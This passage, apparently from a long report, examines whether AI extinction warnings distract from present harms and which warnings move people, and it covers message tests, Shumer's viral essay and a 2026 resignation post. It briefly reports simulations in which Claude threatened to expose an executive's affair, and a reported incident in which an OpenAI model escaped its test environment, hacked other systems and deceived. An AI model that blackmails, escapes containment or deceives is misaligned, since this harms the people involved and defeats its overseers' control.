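They answer that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and that executives had plenty of influence before anyone discussed extinction. They also think that frightening people would be a risky way for companies to avoid regulation. They cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, as an example of a politician who still paid attention to present harms. In 2024 he signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

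These replies show that nobody has proved the objection, but they don't refute it. One governor is a small sample, and a legislature that passes laws on deepfakes might have passed stronger ones if it hadn't also spent months on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that "some" distraction is possible. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may help with present harms but do little about extinction, so a regulator with a limited budget might have to choose between the two.

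Extinction warnings don't seem to have crowded other harms out of the news, since existential risks ranked fifth of the six kinds of harm in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. Researchers' concerns are widely spread too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, then the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%.

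The funding figures come from two American foundations that support work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but gave no timetable.

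So the critics' own organisations had not lost money by the end of 2023. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, and spending on AI of all kinds was growing. If money for preventing extinction grew faster, the share going to present harms would have fallen even as the amount rose. Testing this would require comparing both kinds of funding over several years, along with academic posts and talented researchers' time.

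### Where the objection stands

When the Zurich paper came out, Narayanan, who had co-written the line about sucked-up oxygen, publicly admitted having been wrong about distraction and mentioned having changed position more than a year earlier. Narayanan distinguished between distraction of individuals, which the experiments had tested, and distraction among the coalitions that influence policy. Narayanan thought the second had not happened either, because campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics had repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

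Some of them now cooperate. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign against the development of superhuman AI, also support it. Endorsing a shared declaration takes less commitment than sharing a budget, but it would be odd for the unions to endorse it if they thought these campaigners were drawing attention away from their members' jobs.

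Other critics have not changed their view. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender as saying that companies tell people to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and exploited workers. In October 2026 Gebru called claims of existential risk overblown and argued that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) discusses Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff's argument that the story of a machine takeover distracts the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power.

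These critics can no longer plausibly claim that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about present harms, at least not after one short exposure. They can still argue that legislators have limited time, and a study of how committees divided their hearings before and after 2023 would begin to test this. Their best remaining argument is probably about remedies. A rule that keeps powerful models secret for safety can make it harder for outsiders to find bias or security flaws, even if the public and lawmakers care about both dangers.

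Much of the dispute is about how likely extinction is. Richards and colleagues called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, and anyone who agrees will think time spent on it is wasted, even if it takes no attention away from present harms. Someone who puts the chance at 5%, like the median researcher in the 2023 survey, may accept somewhat less attention to present harms in order to address that risk.

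## Which warnings persuade people: three tests from 2025 and 2026

The Zurich experiments found that a few headlines about extinction make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Campaigners need more than that, because a person can accept that AI might kill everyone and still do nothing about it. Debates about which warnings "work" often mix up four outcomes:

- belief: what people think is true or likely
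- worry: how much it troubles them
- support for policy: what they want governments or companies to do
- action: what they do themselves, such as signing a petition or phoning a politician

Three tests from 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict each other, largely because they measured different outcomes. Extinction warnings came last in one test, while warnings of catastrophe changed people's answers within about an hour in the other two.

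### The Seismic message test

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public and that warnings about nearer harms would do better. They are campaigners as well as researchers, from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand regulation. They accept that AI could cause extinction, so they have no obvious motive to play down the danger. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes after surveying five countries in June 2025, so it was partly testing its own advice.

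On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans from five online panels compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, and the researchers weighted the answers by age, education, 2024 presidential vote and other characteristics.

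Jobs was the most persuasive theme. Children came second, with all three messages doing about equally well, and weapons did moderately well. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so Trippenbach and colleagues overstate the result when they call it the weakest theme "across all demographics" in their abstract.

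The method only compares the messages with each other, so some theme has to come last even if all of them are moving. Suppose a jobs message would persuade 12% of people to sign a petition and an extinction message 11%. If people reliably sensed this small difference, the extinction message could lose nearly every comparison and finish far behind, despite bringing in almost as many signatures.

Three messages per theme is also very few. One mental-health message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it worsened the whole theme's result. Without it, people picked the mental-health messages as best about as often as worst. Differently worded extinction messages might also have done better.

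A more basic problem is that people are poor judges of what will persuade them. In a test described in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said they would respond to gentle, polite climate messages, but urgent instructions and pictures of floods worked better when researchers tried out messages on 350,000 people. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give reason for a similar doubt about the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

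A British trial from March 2026 came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned people to read about different AI harms. According to its own summary in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, it tested 11 arguments on 3,467 participants. Reading about environmental damage made people most willing to act, and reading about extinction made them least willing. Anger was more strongly associated with action than fear. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) gives scores for willingness to act of 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs and 14 for extinction. The index appears to set the top argument at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act.

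More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which argument persuaded people to sign. Extinction came last in two tests that used different methods in different countries, which is fairly good evidence that it is a weak way to get the general public to act. The results differ more on what works best. Jobs came first in Seismic's test but ranked much lower in Britain, and Seismic didn't test an environmental message.

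### Why extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological explanations.

The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview, often by playing down or rejecting the message. Trippenbach and colleagues expect a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to catch attention and then provoke this reaction.

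People also have a poor intuition for exponential growth. If someone puts one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and doubles the number on each square after that, the 64th square needs more than nine quintillion grains (2⁶³), far more than most people would guess. An AI that speeds up its own development might likewise improve slowly for a while and then extremely fast, which can sound absurd to someone who expects steady progress.

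Finally, extinction is unrelated to most people's everyday lives. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. A parent can easily imagine a lonely child confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has any experience with a superintelligence.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed these explanations from other fields and did not test them on AI. The idea that people avoid thinking about death fits their own evidence worst. They show that searches for "AI suicide" surged after news about the death of a 16-year-old, and in the message test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality. They also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion, and point out that its viewers knew pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World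 War. This may explain why the film felt real, but not why viewers were willing to engage with a story about mass death.

Poor intuition for growth is also a limited explanation. It affects how soon people expect a danger, but they can understand a plain statement that AI could kill everyone without thinking about growth. The lack of a personal link is the most convincing of the three explanations, although inequality and mental health affect many people's lives and warnings about them still did poorly.

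A simpler possibility is that many people don't believe the claim. Some people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement objected to its comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that such comparisons might cause a backlash if they don't seem credible, but notes that the data don't clearly show this. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives another explanation: a story in which everyone dies has nobody to rescue and leaves the reader powerless.

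### A book talk at Harvard

The slogan is also the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares presented the book's argument at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the subject with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took audience questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, for instance that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Soares and Kestin also ran the survey and wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped evaluate his own talk.

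About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the questions before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed "largely unimpeded". The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Because the median can only move by whole ranges, this doesn't mean that estimates rose by 20 points. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

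| How much people had known about the argument | Number | Raised their estimate (%) | Lowered it (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

One more person had known nothing. Newcomers changed their views most, as we would expect if the talk gave them arguments the others had already heard. The apparent reversal among experts comes from two people.

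Chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall rise. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. Kestin and Soares compared how probable this split is under two assumptions: that 29 in 35 changes go up, or that half do:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700

The observed split is therefore about 3,700 times more probable under the first assumption. This ratio somewhat overstates the support for that assumption, because the figure of 29 in 35 was chosen after the answers were known.

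But ruling out chance doesn't show that the arguments persuaded anyone. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may give the answer the speaker hopes for, even in an anonymous poll. They may answer an unfamiliar question differently the second time simply because they have thought about it. A comparison group that heard a talk on another subject and answered the same questions twice would have helped with the second problem. Respondents also reported their prior knowledge only after the event, when those who had just changed their minds might feel they had known very little. This alone could produce some of the pattern in the table.

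Because the audience was self-selected, the answers show only that some interested people will give higher estimates right after hearing the case in person. They don't show what those people thought a month later.

### What one reading session changed

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) was designed to test whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it. Critics of the pause letter had complained that such language makes software look responsible for what its builders do. Between January and May 2026, the team randomly assigned Americans with no background in computer science to read different packets of articles, each seven or eight pages long. Two packets were about language models and two were about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. For each subject, one packet used human-like language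 and the other avoided it. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

The wording made little difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two subjects, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures, including how much responsibility people assigned to the AI itself for harm, and was inconclusive on the other. These results don't rule out an effect from years of such language.

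The researchers also wanted to check that a single session could change anyone's answers, so they gave a fifth group a "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, the New York Times article on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. After the team excluded people who failed a reading test, 97 remained in this group and 718 in the others.

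The table gives average scores on scales four points wide. Higher scores mean a better view of AI's effect on society, more confidence in safety testing, or more agreement that humans may lose control. The last column combines the other four groups.

| Measure | Doomsday, before | Doomsday, after | Change | Change in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
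| Confidence in safety testing | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| Humans may lose control | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.55 |

The first two changes are clear. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing, and the team treats anything above 10 as strong evidence.

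The drop in the last row occurred because the questions changed, so it doesn't show that reading about AI escaping human control made people less afraid of it. Beforehand, participants judged statements that are hard to deny, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards, they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, but least in the Doomsday group.

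Hou and colleagues call this result inconclusive because they tested only the change within the Doomsday group. The comparison with the other groups suggests that the packet strengthened the belief that humans could lose control, by about 0.4 points, or about 0.2 compared with only the packets on language models. This estimate is rough but more informative than the fall of 0.14.

The packet combined an argument, a famous scientist and a vivid incident, so the experiment can't show which of them changed people's views. The packet also covered harms well short of extinction, such as Hinton's fear of a flood of false information. Everyone answered straight after reading. Hou and colleagues also paid them $16.50 to read to the end, while many people outside an experiment would have stopped at the headline.

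### The results side by side

| Outcome | Seismic message test | Harvard talk | Doomsday packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | not measured | average estimate of existential risk up 6 points | worse view of AI's effect on society, less confidence in safety testing |
| Worry | not measured | not measured | not measured directly |
| Support for policy | not measured | 93% agreed before and 96% after that the risk should be a global priority | not measured |
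| Action | extinction ranked last for stated willingness to act | not measured | not measured |

The message test is therefore consistent with the other two. A text can convince people that AI is dangerous but get fewer of them to sign something than a text about jobs does. None of the three tests measured worry directly. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of participants said they were at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 56% said they were at least moderately more supportive of federal regulation. But asking people whether an article just changed their mind encourages them to say yes.

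People may hardly need a frightening message to support AI policy. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked American voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority*, reports support between 59% and 78%, and 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. At Harvard, agreement was so high before the talk that it had almost no room to rise. Most people already agree with the proposals when a pollster asks, but campaigners lack people who care enough to act.

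### Did the Seismic conclusion survive September 2026?

In July and August 2026, shortly before a researcher's resignation post about extinction went viral in September, the consultancy Engagious tested campaign scripts on groups of conservative and liberal Americans. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script based its case for catastrophic risk on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced the warnings with a real incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as fearmongering.

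These were focus groups, and Engagious gives no figures. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may explain only part of the result. In the first round, participants had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which is more evidence that support for policy is separate from belief in the danger.

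The result fits part of Trippenbach and colleagues' argument surprisingly well. They recommend stories of real harm because people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and by August 2026 there was an example of loss of control. Their test couldn't separate the effect of a message's subject from the effect of its concreteness, because they treated extinction as abstract by nature. A better test would compare vivid and abstract messages about both jobs and loss of control.

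Their strongest claim, that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message of existential risk, now looks wrong given the reach of the September post. Their practical advice holds up better. They expected bold warnings to win attention and then lose people, and a view count can't show whether that happened.

Local campaigns against data centres, by contrast, have led many people to act. ZNetwork reports that residents sent Seattle's council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the roughly 300 people at a London march by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. The comparison is unfair because marching takes far more effort than signing, and the Future of Life Institute's statement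 against superintelligence has far more signatures than the petition. However, the Pennsylvania petition stopped the project, while no petition has led a frontier lab to stop training.

Pressure over nearer harms is much less certain to also reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could help with larger dangers. They admit the anger might instead produce age limits for chatbots and then fade. Opponents of a data centre may likewise be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere.

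## "Something Big Is Happening": an enthusiastic user sounds the alarm

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans which messages would make them act, and warnings about lost jobs came first. On 10 February 2026, Matt Shumer posted such a warning, an essay of about 5,000 words called "Something Big Is Happening". It got more than 80 million views on X. Shumer was 26 and ran OthersideAI, which makes the AI writing assistant HyperWrite. He loved what the newest models could do for him but feared their effect on other people's work.

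### The argument

Shumer opens with February 2020, when a few people were worrying about a virus overseas and anyone who stockpiled toilet paper seemed odd. About three weeks later, everything had changed. He thinks AI has reached the same stage, the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

Shumer was convinced by two models released on 5 February, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They came out within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). Shumer could now describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product. The AI wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through the buttons and corrected what didn't work. "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job," he writes in *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026),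 the shortened version that Fortune published a day after the original. In the long version, quoted in *AI and taste* (2026), he says the OpenAI model had something that felt like judgment and like "taste."

He then argues that what happened to programming will happen to law, finance, medicine, accounting and customer service. The labs concentrated on code first, he says, because AI that writes code can help to build better AI. He repeats a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Factory workers displaced by earlier waves of automation could retrain for office work, but Shumer thinks AI will keep improving at whatever people retrain for.

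He thinks most people don't see this coming because they are judging old or inferior products. Those who found ChatGPT unreliable in 2023 were right at the time. He claims that free versions are more than a year behind the paid ones, so judging AI by them is like judging smartphones by a flip phone. He gives no source for that figure.

The longest part of Fortune's version advises readers to pay $20 a month for ChatGPT or Claude, choose the best model instead of the default, and spend an hour a day trying it on their real work. It also advises them to save money, be careful about new debt and rethink what they tell their children about careers.

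### Fear as a reason to sign up

Writers on AI often put the benefits in one place and the dangers in another. For Shumer they are the same abilities, seen by different people:

| Ability | Why it is alarming | Why it is attractive |
|---|---|---|
| AI builds an app from a description | Shumer's own technical work disappears | Anyone can have a working app within an hour |
| AI drafts and reviews documents like a junior lawyer | New lawyers may struggle to find work | A senior partner has a team of associates on call |
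| AI improves every few months | It catches up with whatever people retrain for | A task that half works today will soon work well |

The essay's alarm gives readers a reason to act, and its enthusiasm makes the action appealing. Research on health campaigns has generally found that frightening messages work best when they come with a step that people feel able to take. Buying a $20 subscription is much easier than stopping the development of superintelligence. Shumer also sets a deadline, because he expects knowing the tools to stop being an advantage once everybody knows them. On CNBC, he described his core message as getting workers to try AI so that they can understand what is coming. In *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, Brown also read the essay as a call for people who don't know "a Claude from a Codex" to adopt AI more urgently. We don't know how many of them subscribed as a result.

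Shumer's advice doesn't fit his argument well. Being early can't give everyone an advantage, and if AI does improve at everything, practicing for an hour a day only postpones the loss of a job. Shumer partly admits this when he writes that trusted relationships, physical work and legal responsibility "buy time". He believes that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future and that he has almost no influence over it, but he doesn't suggest any way for readers to influence AI itself, through politics or otherwise.

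### From X to Fortune, television and offices

The essay received roughly half of its views on the first day and nine-tenths within about two days. *Something Big Is Happening*, a section-by-section paraphrase by SeanZoR (2026), recorded 39.7 million views for the essay on 10 February. The count had passed 60 million by the next evening and reached 73 million the following morning. A week later, *The AI panic ignores something important* (Olson, 2026) put it at more than 80 million.

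Several commentators treated these views as reads. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, describes the essay as "read over 70 million times", and the podcaster Fussman (2026) mentions 80 million downloads. But X only counts how often a post appears on a screen. The technology writer Om Malik, who needed a dozen attempts to get through the essay, guaranteed in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (om.co) that very few people had read all of it. The first day's figures still suggest some serious interest, because 106,860 users bookmarked the post and only 60,571 liked it. People bookmark what they intend to read or use later, though many never do.

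According to Malik, Shumer had pitched the essay to Fortune's AI reporter, Sharon Goldman, before posting it, and the magazine's editor-in-chief was enthusiastic about it. Fortune ran its version, and a day later its AI editor called the tone fearmongering.

Fortune's shortened version left out the original essay's discussion of AI that escapes its makers' control, AI that helps to create biological weapons, surveillance states that nobody could ever dismantle, and hopes of curing cancer. On X, Shumer also thought that other professions would probably have less time than the one to five years that AI developers predict, while in Fortune he expected "more disruption, and soon". Anyone who read only Fortune's version therefore got a somewhat milder warning, almost entirely about work.

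The essay then reached people who don't follow AI. Shumer's friends outside the technology industry texted him that colleagues were passing it around their offices. Fussman read the whole essay aloud on his podcast. The writer Haley Nahman recalls in *The "world" according to AI pushers* that she read it in bed, "my chest tightening as I went" (Nahman). She learned only afterwards that people had previously accused Shumer of exaggerating. The essay, which is about protecting one's family, ends by asking readers to share it with someone in their life.

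The essay also appeared during a week of other unsettling news about AI. SFist (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had left Anthropic the day before with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The day after the essay appeared, Zoë Hitzig announced in the New York Times that she had left OpenAI, mainly because of advertising in ChatGPT. Investors were selling shares in software companies, which by Shumer's count had lost $1 trillion in value within a week. The essay may have contributed to the rise in worry about jobs that Quinnipiac University found in March, but the poll can't separate the essay's effect from that of other news that year.

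### Written for his parents, with help from AI

Shumer had spent Super Bowl weekend at home with his parents and struggled to explain the new models to them. Two days after posting the essay, he complained in a New York Magazine interview, reproduced in QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), that most good writing about AI was "written for nerds by nerds". He said he wanted something his parents could believe without having to rely on "their idiot son". His father, a lawyer a few years from retirement, hopes to stop working before the change arrives, according to Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*.

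Shumer was milder in the interviews than in the essay. TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026) summarises his appearance on the online talk show TBPN, where he said that it would be years before AI argued cases in court and that senior lawyers might thrive. He told New York Magazine that hospital nurses probably needn't worry. He also argued that people deserve time to prepare "even if there is a 20% chance" of the change he describes. That is a reasonable argument for a warning, but the essay gives no such percentage, and in it he writes that no work done on a computer is "safe in the medium term".

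Many people dismissed the text because AI had helped to write it. Shumer explained that he had given Claude articles he admired, told it where he agreed and disagreed, and asked it to interview him. He spent more than an hour on the first round of questions. After several more hours he wrote a first draft himself, then asked Claude for criticism and better wording. He argued that the result was "clearly good enough" because it got millions of views. In Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning*, the Washington Post's Megan McArdle argues that if "AI-generated word salad" can convince so many people, they should expect AI to be more disruptive than they had thought.

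The essay's popularity shows that AI can help someone write persuasively, which is a little alarming, but it isn't evidence that the claims are true. The way Shumer worked also undermines his argument. He answered questions, drafted, revised and asked three friends to comment, rather than describing the outcome and leaving for four hours. That process is closer to what he told New York Magazine, where he put current models at about level 50 for code and level 20 for law.

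### What the critics objected to

Most of Shumer's evidence is about himself. He tells an AI what to build and finds the work done, and a few lawyers tell him similar stories. Pedro Pavón, who teaches AI law, calls this evidence "almost entirely personal". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the essay "weaponized hype". In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he complains that there are no data behind the claim that AI writes complex apps without mistakes.

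Shumer did cite one measurement in the long version. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. In November 2025 the figure was nearly five hours, and it had been doubling about every seven months. Marcus points out that the measure requires a model to succeed only half the time, and that the tasks are all in software. If a project consisted of three such tasks, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the model would complete all three only one time in eight (0.5³).

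Marcus also mentions another METR study, in which programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. This is probably the most damaging point to Shumer's argument, since he relies heavily on his own impression of his work. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who is often optimistic about AI, found a similar tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once replaced all the correct recordings of English sounds in her app with subtly wrong ones.

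Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, accepted much of what Shumer wrote about programming but doubted that other work would follow so quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*, explains that software can automatically check whether a program runs, so a company can train a model on millions of such checks, but no equivalent exists for a legal brief or a treatment plan. He cites GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, on which human experts agreed in their assessments only 71% of the time. Kahn infers that companies might ship poor work in about a third of cases. That goes too far, because experts can disagree about which of two usable reports is better. But his main point stands, since a model is harder to train when experts can't agree on what good work looks like.

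The comparison with Covid annoyed people for several reasons. Pavón notes that the virus spread regardless of what institutions did, while AI has to get past budgets, regulators, liability rules and slow organisations. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt*, thought the comparison was bound to frighten people and called the essay's tone irresponsible. It backfired with a writer at The Cannon Online who had distrusted official messages during the pandemic. To that writer, the instruction to practise with AI every day sounded like the instructions to wear masks and get vaccinated.

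Critics also asked what Shumer stood to gain, a common response to warnings about AI. The Daily Wire's Tim Rice mocked him as a man who sells AI tools and tells everyone that the only way out is to pay for "AI tools like his". That is slightly unfair, because Shumer recommended ChatGPT and Claude, not his own HyperWrite. But he invited readers to follow him on X for advice on models, and he has invested in several companies that would profit if AI spreads, including the chip maker Etched. Kumar's *Something Big Is Being Sold* adds that he also gains from paid talks. Kumar checked Shumer's essay claim by claim and found almost nothing false, but concluded that Shumer had removed the context from true statements.

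His record made readers more suspicious. In 2024 Shumer announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". Malik recounts that independent researchers couldn't reproduce its results and that it appeared to be a wrapper around Claude, meaning it passed users' questions to Anthropic's model. Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself. The episode is a good reason to discount his description of a perfect Monday with AI, but it has no bearing on what other people found when they tried the same models.

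### The defence, and his predictions so far

Plenty of others found something similar. The writer and programmer Paul Ford, whom Willison quotes from the New York Times, reported that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November 2025. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, had dismissed AI agents as slop and thought they needed another decade. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recounts that two months later Karpathy had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Such a quick reversal by a prominent sceptic is better evidence than Shumer's enthusiasm. Even Marcus conceded that users can leave the newest systems to work alone more than they could with earlier ones.

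Other defenders valued the essay as an introduction. Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, thought that, unlike Amodei's latest essay, it was something a layperson could understand and discuss over dinner. businessai, in *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, recommended reading it while rejecting its conclusions.

Ten months later, it is possible to check some of the predictions, counting from the date of the essay:

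| Prediction | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI works alone on tasks lasting days | Early 2027 | Reached by May 2026 for software, at a 50% success rate |
| AI works alone for weeks, then on month-long projects | Early 2028, then early 2029 | Too early to judge |
| AI becomes capable of massive disruption to jobs | End of 2026 | No agreed test |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear (Amodei's forecast) | 2027 to 2031 | Too early to judge |
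| Whatever AI "kind of" manages, it does nearly perfectly | August 2026 | Too vague to test for work in general |

The first prediction held up well. In May, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take people 16 hours, or two working days, according to ClawdBytes' *The Great Benchmark Freakout* (2026). An increase from 5 to 16 hours over roughly six months is about 1.7 doublings (log₂(16/5)), or one every three to four months, twice as fast as the trend Shumer cited. Marcus repeated his objections from February that the graph uses a 50% success rate and covers only software. Both objections are correct, but Shumer still had the direction right and was, if anything, too cautious about the speed.

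The METR result can't show whether AI will affect lawyers and accountants as it has programmers, which was the part of the essay that frightened people. Shumer predicted that AI would be able to disrupt jobs by the end of 2026 but that the effects would take longer to spread through the economy, so a steady job market wouldn't prove him wrong yet. Kahn still expected AI to transform knowledge work massively by 2029, so their timelines differ by only a few years.

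Forecasts of mass unemployment also have opponents with money at stake. *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in May the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz dismissed such forecasts as bad economics. The firm is a much bigger investor in AI than the investor who had warned that the technology would take people's jobs.

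### Power users, doubters and resisters

Readers who disagreed sharply about the essay had often used different products. Axios' *The three realities of AI*, from the spring of 2026, divides people into three camps. Power users run AI agents around the clock and swap tips on automating their work. Doubters see glitchy chatbots and viral failures, and don't use the tools' full capabilities. Resisters understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it.

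Shumer's working day could be familiar to other heavy users of AI. TechRadar's *I tried to tell you about living in AI Time* (2026), by a journalist who had been giving similar warnings for over a year, calls his essay one of the most important of the AI age. Karpathy, who by then spent 16 hours a day directing many AI agents, complained that many people judge AI by one session with the free version of ChatGPT. The same Axios article cites an Anthropic report from March, which finds that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. That supports Shumer's advice to practise, although people whose work suits AI are also the most likely to keep using it and become experienced.

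To someone who last tried a chatbot in 2024, "usually perfect" sounds like an advertisement. Shumer tells such readers that their experience is out of date, and he had a point about programming, where Karpathy's own view was out of date within two months. But they can check this only by doing what he recommends, which costs $20, and asking for money is a poor way to win over someone who suspects a sales pitch. *AI and taste* doubts that he would convince any firm sceptic.

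Shumer seems not to have expected resisters among his readers. They may accept his account of what AI can do and conclude that someone should stop it, as many data centre protesters have. They find it insulting that his warning ends with advice to subscribe. Axios groups them with a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, which makes them look more extreme than most of them probably are.

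The three camps leave out some of the essay's best critics. Kumar uses AI tools every day, and Harry Khachatrian, a software engineer, insisted that AI "can't do any of what's described here". Neither needed a better model or more practice to form an opinion. The camps also overlap. In Quinnipiac's poll, strong excitement and strong concern were both most common among people who felt well informed about AI, and Shumer felt both.

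## A resignation in September 2026: how one warning reached a mass audience

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon posted on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and that AI could kill everyone. His post passed 80 million views by the next morning. Matt Shumer's earlier essay about AI and jobs got about 80 million views on X within a week.

Coxon was 27, held no senior position and, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, had never tweeted before. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) describes him as a core contributor to OpenAI's GPT-4o who moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. A week before he quit, he switched from training models to researching how to make them safer.

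### The first evening

Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted anything. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reports that the newspaper's story appeared 18 minutes before the thread. The seven posts made roughly this argument:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic are racing to build superintelligence that improves itself, and neither is acting responsibly.
2. Such systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power.
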